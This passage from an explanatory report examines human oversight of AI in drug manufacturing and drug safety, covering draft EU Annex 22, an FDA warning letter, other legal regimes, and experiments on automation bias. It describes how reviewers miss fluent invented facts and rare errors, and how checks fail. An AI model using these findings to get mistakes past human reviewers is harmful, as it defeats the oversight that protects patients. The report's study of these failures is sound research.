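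CIOMS asks an organisation to consider a manual step when AI performs worse than people. The draft annex goes further and allows AI to replace a process only if it performs at least as well. A company whose software fails this test can keep its inspectors, improve the software, or have the software advise an inspector who makes the decision. Clause 4.3 is less clear about the last option, because a model that only advises someone may not count as replacing a process.

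The draft also calls for enough test data to calculate the results "with adequate statistical confidence", but doesn't specify a confidence level. Suppose the company tests its software on 1,000 cracked vials. If a score of 96% is enough, the software has to find 960. If the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie at or above 96%, the software has to find about 971, even if the company treats the inspectors' figure as exact. A regulatory inspector and the company could easily disagree about which reading is right.

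An expert in the process must approve the criteria before testing begins, and the criteria may differ between subgroups such as factory sites or types of defect. It is unclear from the draft whether clause 4.3 applies to each subgroup separately. If it doesn't, a company could still set a lower target for a difficult subgroup.

Under Clause 9.2, a model should have a suitable confidence threshold, and if its confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer. Like the CIOMS rule, the clause only requires the company to consider this option, although Drapeau describes it as a threshold that forces an "undecided" result. The clause also doesn't specify what should happen to an undecided vial. A person could inspect it, but the company could also throw it away, which would be safe and probably cheaper.

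### Less testing in exchange for more review

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 contain the draft's most detailed requirements for people. They apply when a model gives input to a human decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes that decision. The company must describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had, the operator may have to review or test every output.

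Here, somebody has to check the results if the company hasn't shown that the model performs well, however good the model is. A full test that demonstrated its performance might remove this duty.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the company uses the model. Suppose a proper test needs 500 cases, and three experts each spend ten minutes per case deciding the right answer. That is a one-time effort of 250 hours. If the model produces 2,000 outputs a year and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 333 hours every year, so the company would do better to test the model. With only 100 outputs a year, the review takes about 17 hours, and a full test would hardly be worth the time.

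A company that has barely tested a model doesn't know where the model fails, so it can't tell the reviewer what to look for. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool graded the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved manufacturing process. The quality team approved every grade, and each one looked reasonable. But when the client compared several months of results, it found that the tool had never graded a deviation from one site as high risk.

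The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but it was used at a packaging site. When it found none of the key words from its training data, such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low risk, or medium at most. Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

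A duty to review every output would not have helped, since the team was already doing that, but other parts of the draft might have. Under clause 3.2, companies would divide their cases into subgroups, for example by site, and under clause 10.4 they would monitor whether incoming data still fit the intended use. The case is only one consultant's account of one client, but it is a good reason to doubt that review can make up for a missing test, at least when each error looks plausible on its own.

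Companies may also struggle to show that a reviewer is consistent. Bhandari finds that most teams have far more practice in testing software than in testing reviewers. Drapeau proposes testing reviewers on specific failures under realistic time pressure, such as whether they spot an invented reference or an altered fact. Each qualification would cover one use of one version of a system, and the company would have to reassess it when the system, version or use changes. The draft annex does not require anything this specific, but following Drapeau's scheme would give a company some evidence to show an inspector.

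### Generative AI

The strictest part of the draft is its scope, which allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications. They may use it in other applications, but qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose.

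Under this ban, a company shouldn't use a language model for a critical task even if an expert reads every word of the output. The draft's firmest requirement for human responsibility therefore applies to the uses where least is at stake. Much depends on which uses count as critical. A language model that summarises old deviations for an investigator may affect product quality only indirectly, because the investigator decides what to do. But a poor summary could easily lead the investigator to the wrong cause.

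The draft singles out models whose answers vary, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Drapeau gives better reasons for treating language models differently. A manufacturer usually can't inspect the data a supplier used to train the model, so it can't prove that its test cases were new to the model. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing, and the model can give wrong answers with high confidence. Reviewing each output doesn't fully solve any of these problems, though a manufacturer could reduce some of them by choosing a model whose version it controls.

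### The consultation and what followed

The consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* now lists it as closed. It drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked for permission to use generative AI in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supported it. According to EMA's notes (2026), the regulators took no position on the request and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year.

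The regulators then began to reconsider the ban. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports from an industry conference in Copenhagen that they had finished reviewing the comments by April. Many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model a company uses to how the model affects product quality and patient safety, and how the company can reduce the risks.

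The agency held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafters. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions EMA sent to the experts. Many concern guardrails, which are technical checks that limit what a model can do or catch its errors. The agency asked how much human oversight a company still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

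The last question matters most for the ban. If the answer is yes, the drafters could replace the ban on a technology with a shorter list of decisions that generative AI may not make or influence. If the answer is no, a human reviewer could become one of the requirements for using a language model in critical work, and much more would depend on the vague wording of clauses 3.3 and 10.5.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics, including human oversight, to speakers from industry and professional associations. These speakers know how factories work, but their associations' members stand to gain from looser rules. The agency also invited academics and other regulators, and it expects a report on the experts' contributions.

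The ban was still in the published text in the autumn. Bhandari's column of 4 November 2026 describes the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could change. According to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to meet on 25 and 26 November. The text would still have to be published after the handover, and the agency hoped it would be published by the end of the year, which left little room for delay.

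Drapeau thinks the outcome will change less than companies expect, because a qualified person will make the final decision with or without the ban. Drapeau is probably right about who will decide, but the ban means reviewers don't have to catch a language model's mistakes in the most dangerous uses. If it were lifted, patients would depend on how well reviewers catch those mistakes.

### The FDA's warning letter

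The United States has already enforced a duty to review AI output in medicines manufacturing. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated 2 April, lists violations at a small manufacturer of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used them to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the instructions for making each batch.

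The agency objected that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. It also said the company had relied too heavily on AI. The company had distributed its products without first validating its process, which means showing that the process reliably gives a product of the right quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because it never appeared in its AI agent's output.

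The case is extreme because the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The factory would have broken the rules even without AI, so the letter gives little indication of how the agency would treat a careful manufacturer that only lightly checks the documents its software produces.

Under US manufacturing rules much older than current AI, a company's quality unit must approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect a medicine's quality, whoever wrote them. The agency applied this to AI by requiring an authorised member of the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" used for manufacturing compliance if production resumes. An owner who relies on the AI to learn what the law requires lacks the knowledge to do that review.

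Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, soon made the point more generally. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes him as saying that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before the company acts on it. The article raises the question of how much review this involves, and in particular whether a company may review less once it has validated a more reliable tool. Without an answer, quality staff have good reason to check everything thoroughly, since the agency could hold them responsible for whatever they approve.

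The letter makes no exception for accurate software, but it doesn't require full human control. A reviewer may read an AI-written specification, find it correct and approve it unchanged. The EU draft could well be stricter in the same case. Production instructions directly affect product quality, so using a language model to write them may count as a critical application. If it does, approval by the quality unit would not make it acceptable.

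### Rules in other fields

Governments have imposed comparable duties on welfare offices, hospitals, insurers and others. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. A US health regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, covers machine translation in health programmes that receive federal money. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits automated decisions about individuals, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

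| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the person must do | Would better AI performance lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 | The company tested a model less because a person makes the decision | Decide, under monitoring, and perhaps review every output | Not alone, but fuller testing might |
| Draft Annex 22, scope | Generative AI in a non-critical use | Make sure the output suits its purpose | No |
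| US manufacturing rules, as applied in the warning letter | AI output used for manufacturing compliance | Review and clear it for the quality unit | No exception given |
| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | Make the final decision | No, though safeguards can lower the level |
| 45 CFR 92.201 | Text that is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access, that must be accurate, or that is complex, technical or non-literal | Review the translation as a qualified translator | No |
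| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Decide as a licensed clinician competent in the issue | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, or intervene on request where an exception allows automation | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that the Act classes as high-risk | Monitor the system and be able to disregard, override or stop it | No |

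The translation rule comes closest to the CIOMS condition on complex and ambiguous cases. It is a fixed rule based on what the text is for, so a hospital that translates instructions for taking a medicine must have a qualified human translator review the translation. The English word "once" is a notorious risk because it is also the Spanish word for eleven. If "once a day" reaches a Spanish-speaking patient with "once" left in English and the rest translated, the error could be fatal.

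Because the rule is so broad, even easy sentences need review. Hospitals can't exempt a language or type of document, even when measurements show that the software has outperformed their translators on it. But the translator only has to review the text, so the hospital still saves the time of translating from scratch. A drug company that translates case reports for its own database probably falls outside the regulation, though it could still use its criteria.

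Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at impact levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement. A questionnaire determines the level, and a score above 50% puts a project at level III or higher. If the project has most of the listed safeguards, the government deducts 15% from its score, so a project that scores 55% can drop to level II and lose the requirement for a human decision. The safeguards include work on data quality, so better engineering can help move a project near the boundary to level II, but a more accurate system in a level IV use would still need a person to make the final decision.

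Under California's law, AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make those decisions after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law seems to leave insurers free to approve requests automatically. The stricter rule for refusals is sensible because a mistaken one can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money.

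A drug safety company could copy this design by letting software class a report as serious but requiring a person to class it as non-serious. An insurer that approves most requests can automate most of its work this way, but a drug safety company would save less work because "serious", the harmless answer for the patient, is often the rarer one. If software flags 120 of 1,000 reports as serious, people still have to read the other 880.

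Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, so it does not apply if a person takes part in the decision. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

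Organisations might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The article rarely matters in drug safety, because coding a case of jaundice or finding a safety signal does not determine the patient's rights or benefits.

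Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act usually doesn't require a person to decide every case. The main exception is remote identification by face or other biometric features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless a law waives this requirement for some police or border work.

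These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention drug safety work. The Act also exempts some listed uses in which AI only prepares material for a human assessment, if the AI doesn't profile people. Keeping a person in charge can therefore take a system out of the high-risk class and remove the legal duty to provide oversight.

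None of these laws lets a company replace a person by proving that its software is better. One reason is that they protect more than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused an operation can explain their circumstances to a person, who can consider information the system didn't collect. The harm from keeping a less accurate person in charge will grow, however, if AI becomes clearly more accurate than the clinicians and officials it assists.

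The reason for ignoring performance is much weaker in drug safety, because the patients whose reports a company codes aren't waiting for a decision about themselves. They and later patients need someone to find dangerous reactions in time. A rule for this work should take performance into account, as both CIOMS and draft Annex 22 do.

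## What makes a person fully in control rather than a checker?

A company can keep a manual step but set it up so that the person only confirms what the software proposed. A person in full control can reach the final output without accepting the AI's answer. Whether they can do this depends on when they see that answer, what else they can look at, and what happens if they disagree.

### Four ways to assess one case

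Take the jaundice report again. A physician at the company has to judge how likely it is that the blood pressure medicine was the cause, and could do so in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | What the physician does | Full human control? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Reads the doctor's letter, looks up the medicine and chooses a category such as "probable" | Yes |
| AI gathers material | Chooses a category using the letter and a file of dates, test results and similar cases compiled by software | Yes, if the physician can look beyond the file |
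| Physician answers first | Records a category, then sees the AI's category and may change their own | Yes, if the physician is free to keep the first answer |
| AI drafts, physician approves | Reads a finished assessment and accepts or changes it | Usually not |

Software that only gathers material can still influence the physician's verdict by leaving something out. If the file omits a positive hepatitis test, the physician may well blame the medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes such omission errors, in which people fail to act because the AI did not prompt them, from commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. To keep full control, the physician needs the original letter and its attachments, and the file shouldn't suggest a likely cause.

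There is some evidence that professionals can use prepared material without copying its conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found that a computer program could not reliably identify which doctors' notes came from chatbot-assisted consultations. But the notes would also have looked alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The doctors could also question their patients, whereas a drug safety physician usually has only documents, so a gap in the file would probably do more damage.

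A physician who answers before seeing the AI's answer has reached a conclusion without it, so they have full control even if they later change their mind. They would lose that control if the company automatically used the AI's category whenever it differed from the physician's.

When the AI writes a draft, the physician can usually change the category. But to reach an independent answer, they would have to read the letter as if there were no draft, and then the draft would save little time. A physician who does this has full control. A company that relies on this arrangement should be able to show that its physicians work this way, because their signatures would look the same either way.

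### A mathematical version of the distinction

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe these differences with ideas from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They treat the person as an "oracle" that a machine can consult, and ask whether the person's answer can change the result. In simplified notation, let x be the case, m(x) the machine's answer, q(x) whatever the machine shows the person, and h the person's judgement. Two of their categories are then:

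trivial monitoring: output = m(x), or no output if the person stops the process

endpoint action: output = h(q(x))

A physician who can only click "approve" or "reject" is doing trivial monitoring, because they can block the machine's answer but can't replace it. They perform an endpoint action if they choose the category themselves. Access to the original documents also matters, because in the formula the physician's judgement applies only to q(x), which is what the machine shows them. Even an excellent physician can go wrong if q(x) leaves out the hepatitis test.

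In the third category, involved interaction, the person's answers repeatedly change what the machine does next, with no fixed limit on the number of exchanges. The physician might correct a start date, ask about other medicines and have the software redo its analysis. Chiodo and colleagues favour this arrangement because the person has more influence and more chances to notice a problem. But it also makes it harder to establish afterwards whether the person or the AI caused an error, even with a complete log.

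Their scheme is good at identifying manual steps that can't change anything, but it can't distinguish between the arrangements in the table, because gathering material, answering first and approving an editable draft would all count as endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues recognise the problem in the SCHUFA case about credit scores. A lender that looks only at the score appears to make a decision, but a machine could easily do the same, so they class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. Similarly, a physician could exchange twenty messages with the software without ever forming an opinion. Chiodo and colleagues' case for involved interaction is theoretical, and a company that adopts it would benefit from having the physician record a category before the conversation starts.

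### The conditions of real control

The related idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and acknowledges that it still has no agreed definition. One influential account, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, requires that the process behind a decision responds to reasons and that a person can regard that process as their own. In the jaundice case, the category should change if the physician learns of a positive hepatitis test, and the physician should be able to explain and answer for the result.

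Chiodo and colleagues also cite more practical conditions from Sterz and colleagues. People who oversee an AI need to understand it, have the self-control to act on their own judgement and the power to intervene, and share the purpose of the oversight. For a drug safety physician, this means having the source documents, enough time and competence, the authority to overrule the software, and no penalty for disagreeing.

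The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame shows what can happen when people have too little information. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm system sent the employee on duty the message "fire" without the exact location. The guard he phoned went to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. People were in the loop throughout, but they could not check the alarm with the information they had. Similarly, a physician who receives only the AI's summary of a letter cannot check it against the original.

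Authority to overrule means that the correction takes effect. In Liu and Xu's example, a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, and the system must let the doctor change it and then use the changed version. In drug safety, the database has to store the physician's category and send it to the authorities, and no later software step may change it back.

If a careful assessment takes 12 minutes, a physician can complete 40 in an eight-hour day. A target of 100 a day leaves less than five minutes for each one, so the physician will have to accept most drafts without reading the letters properly.

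The physician must also be competent to do the assessment alone, an ability that may fade if software does most of the work. A course on AI is no substitute for knowing how drugs damage the liver, but someone who knows the subject and not the software may not realise, for example, that it handles vague dates badly.

If agreeing with the AI takes one click but disagreeing requires a written justification, the extra work is a small penalty for disagreeing and gives a busy physician a reason to agree. The company can remove this difference by asking for a short reason in both cases. It also shouldn't measure physicians' performance by how often they agree with the AI. CIOMS wants staff to feel able to challenge the system on the basis of their experience.

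A person overseeing an AI system can also be penalized by being blamed for its failures. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, only the employee behind the wheel faced criminal liability. She had been looking away from the road, but the car's first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. Chiodo and colleagues warn against using people in such positions as scapegoats for badly designed systems.

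### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can affect people who have all the formal powers they need. The best-known older experiment is a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

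Experience clearly helped, but the experts still did badly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer simulation with language models, also found that radiology training strongly protected against automation bias, though its sample was small. The Dratsch figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, because few companies would use a system that is wrong in 30% of cases.

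A randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

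These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the recommendations without planted errors. They named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only half their cases contained a planted error, so if they matched the other group on the rest, the gap in correct first choices on the affected cases was about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice does harm compared with right advice, but not how the doctors would have done alone. It also shows that the course wasn't enough, although doctors without it might have done worse.

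Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so a study of a model's own mistakes is useful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and could change their own. Their accuracy rose overall, but in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

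*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, an automation bias rate of about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. This rate is hard to compare with the dermatology result because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among assessments in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

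None of these experiments involved drug safety staff. A company could run its own, but causality assessments would be hard to score because experts often disagree about the right category. A better test would be to plant factual errors that anyone can check against the letter, such as a wrong start date or an invented test result, and count how many the physicians catch.

### Rare errors and fluent errors

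People tend to miss rare errors more often than frequent ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. CIOMS refers to a 2008 study of visual search by Rich and colleagues. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking too soon and answer "nothing wrong" out of habit. Searching an image differs from checking an argument about causation, so such studies can't show how large the effect would be for case reports.

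Suppose that a company's software makes errors in 100 of 1,000 assessments and physicians catch 80 of them. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the physicians have become less alert and catch 5. The number of uncaught errors falls from 20 to 5, so the company is better off with the new version. But the physicians now have to read 200 assessments for each error they correct, instead of about 12. The company also finds it harder to tell how alert they are. If they catch 5 of 10 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%.

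*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and became less accurate. This is fairly reassuring, but the trial can't measure the low-prevalence effect, because nobody read the same cases with a system that made frequent errors.

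Language models add another difficulty because the facts they invent read as smoothly as the text around them. Suppose the draft on the jaundice case contains the sentence "Tests for viral hepatitis were negative", although the letter never mentions such tests. The sentence looks normal because a careful doctor would have ordered them. To discover that it was invented, the physician has to search the whole letter and find no mention of the tests. A physician who believes the sentence will rule out viral hepatitis, an important alternative explanation, and be more likely to blame the medicine.

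Checking that something is absent is slow, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. Language models may therefore cause more automation bias than older software does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

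### Countermeasures and their evidence

The most obvious countermeasure is to have the person answer before seeing the AI's answer, because this guarantees that they have thought about the case. It doesn't eliminate automation bias, which appeared in both experiments even though the dermatologists and pathologists had all answered first. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so they can't show whether answering first reduces the bias.

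The arrangement does give a company a usable record of every change of mind. In the dermatology study, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A second physician reviewing only these changes would have read 133 of the 736 decisions, or 18%, and had a chance to catch all 23 new errors. They would not have seen the 105 decisions that were wrong both before and after the first physician saw the AI's answer.

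Answering first may also make people too attached to their own view. In more than a third of cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the physician failed to adopt the AI's answer. CIOMS also warns of this mistake and asks staff to stay open to the possibility that an unexpected output is correct. The larger drawback for a company is that the AI saves no time on the assessment, because the physician still does all of it.

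Links to source passages make checking faster, but the evidence on whether they make it better is mixed. Chanda and colleagues had physicians judge whether the AI's citations supported its answer. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they saw no citation they considered supportive, but in only 8 of 23 where they did.

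Trusting the citations was reasonable to some extent, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most physicians found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But by trusting them, physicians also let the remaining errors through. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more kindly, so the citations themselves may have caused only part of the difference.

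Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In causality assessment, links are probably most useful for checking facts. A link to the sentence "jaundice appeared on day 14" lets the physician confirm the date in seconds, but the physician can't tell from that sentence whether the medicine was responsible. The software should find no passage to link to for the invented hepatitis test, and the company could have it flag every statement that lacks a link.

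Warnings have better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. Beside each recommendation, this group also saw a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

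The benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so other models had a good chance of recognising them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models often make the same one, and a green light beside that mistake could make the physician even more confident in it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

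Planted errors can be used to counter automation bias as well as to study it. CIOMS suggests inserting simulated false positives in a training environment, but reports no test of the idea. The experiments with planted errors measured how doctors reacted to them, not whether regular exposure makes people more alert. The idea is plausible, since airports have long projected fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert.

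A company could at least measure what share of errors its physicians catch by planting some deliberately. If it planted 100 and the physicians caught half, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The company should spread the errors out over time, because 100 in a single week would make the physicians unusually watchful. The errors should include missed reactions as well as false alarms, and the company must make sure that none reaches the real database.

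Limits on workload have the least direct evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias was about 7% with or without time pressure, but when it occurred under time pressure, the experts' estimates were further from the truth. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that fatigue and frequent false alarms may have contributed when two men allegedly brought firearms past the AI scanners and human checkers at a Melbourne stadium in 2025. Neither source tests a cap on the number of cases. A company could find a suitable limit by having physicians do 20, 40 and 60 assessments a day and comparing how many planted errors they catch at each pace.

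## Does keeping a person in control give better results?

People usually do better with AI than without it. But when the AI is more accurate than they are, giving them the final decision tends to produce worse results than the AI alone. Researchers can detect this only by testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI on the same task. Suppose people get 80% of cases right, the AI gets 90%, and people using the AI get 85%. Researchers who never tested the AI alone would report a five-point gain and miss that the AI was five points more accurate without a person deciding.

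### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined experiments that had measured all three. Their meta-analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, started from 5,126 papers and kept 74. These described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results. The tasks and scoring varied widely, so they converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

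g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparator) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did clearly better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an average g of −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two measured scores is likely to include some good luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

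One research team in the meta-analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better by itself. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

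A simple calculation shows how much these people could have gained. If people and AI make independent errors, and somebody always picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, accuracy is:

1 − (people's error rate × AI's error rate)

That gives about 95% for the birds and 88% for the hotel reviews. The bird watchers achieved most of the possible gain over the AI, while the people judging reviews did worse than it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

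In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about people who record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Adding an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's advice made no significant difference on average.

### What the split means for the three conditions

The split broadly supports the rule's performance condition. If a company's staff assess causality better than its software, they should keep control of the decision, and they will probably do even better if they can consult the software. If the software is better, the experiments give no reason to expect a person with the final say to improve accuracy.

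The wording of the condition is a problem because a system can be "suboptimal" and still be better than the staff. Suppose software misses 10% of serious reports and staff miss 15%. The company may well decide that 10% is too many, but giving the decision back to the same staff would probably lead to more missed reports. It would do better to improve the software or find more skilled reviewers.

For ambiguous cases, we should compare people and AI on those cases alone, as the theory of deferral also implies. We can't do this with the meta-analysis, because it compares averages for whole tasks. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be harmful or very helpful.

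The split supports the risk condition least. If a company keeps a person in charge of a high-risk task that the AI does better, it should expect lower average accuracy. It needs evidence, or at least a good argument, that the person prevents enough of the worst errors to make up for this.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers still don't test the AI alone.

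The newer analysis also casts some doubt on the 2024 gain of 0.46 for tasks that people do better, which may not hold for generative AI. In the newer analysis, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. A drug safety company whose staff outperform its language model should therefore test whether consulting the model helps them.

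Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits with letting software fill in a case report while a physician judges causality. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments with a division of labour may have differed in other ways, so the division itself may not explain the better results.

This analysis is a preprint, and its method is new. The researchers did the human checks themselves, on 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the results of the 30 papers it checked. The two agents could have made the same mistakes. Still, the main finding matches that of the 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

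### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from real work comes from MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores from 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. They decided whether to call a woman back for further tests. The plan at the trial's launch, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, gave them less control over the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, which would lead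 to an automatic recall unless they were obvious false positives.

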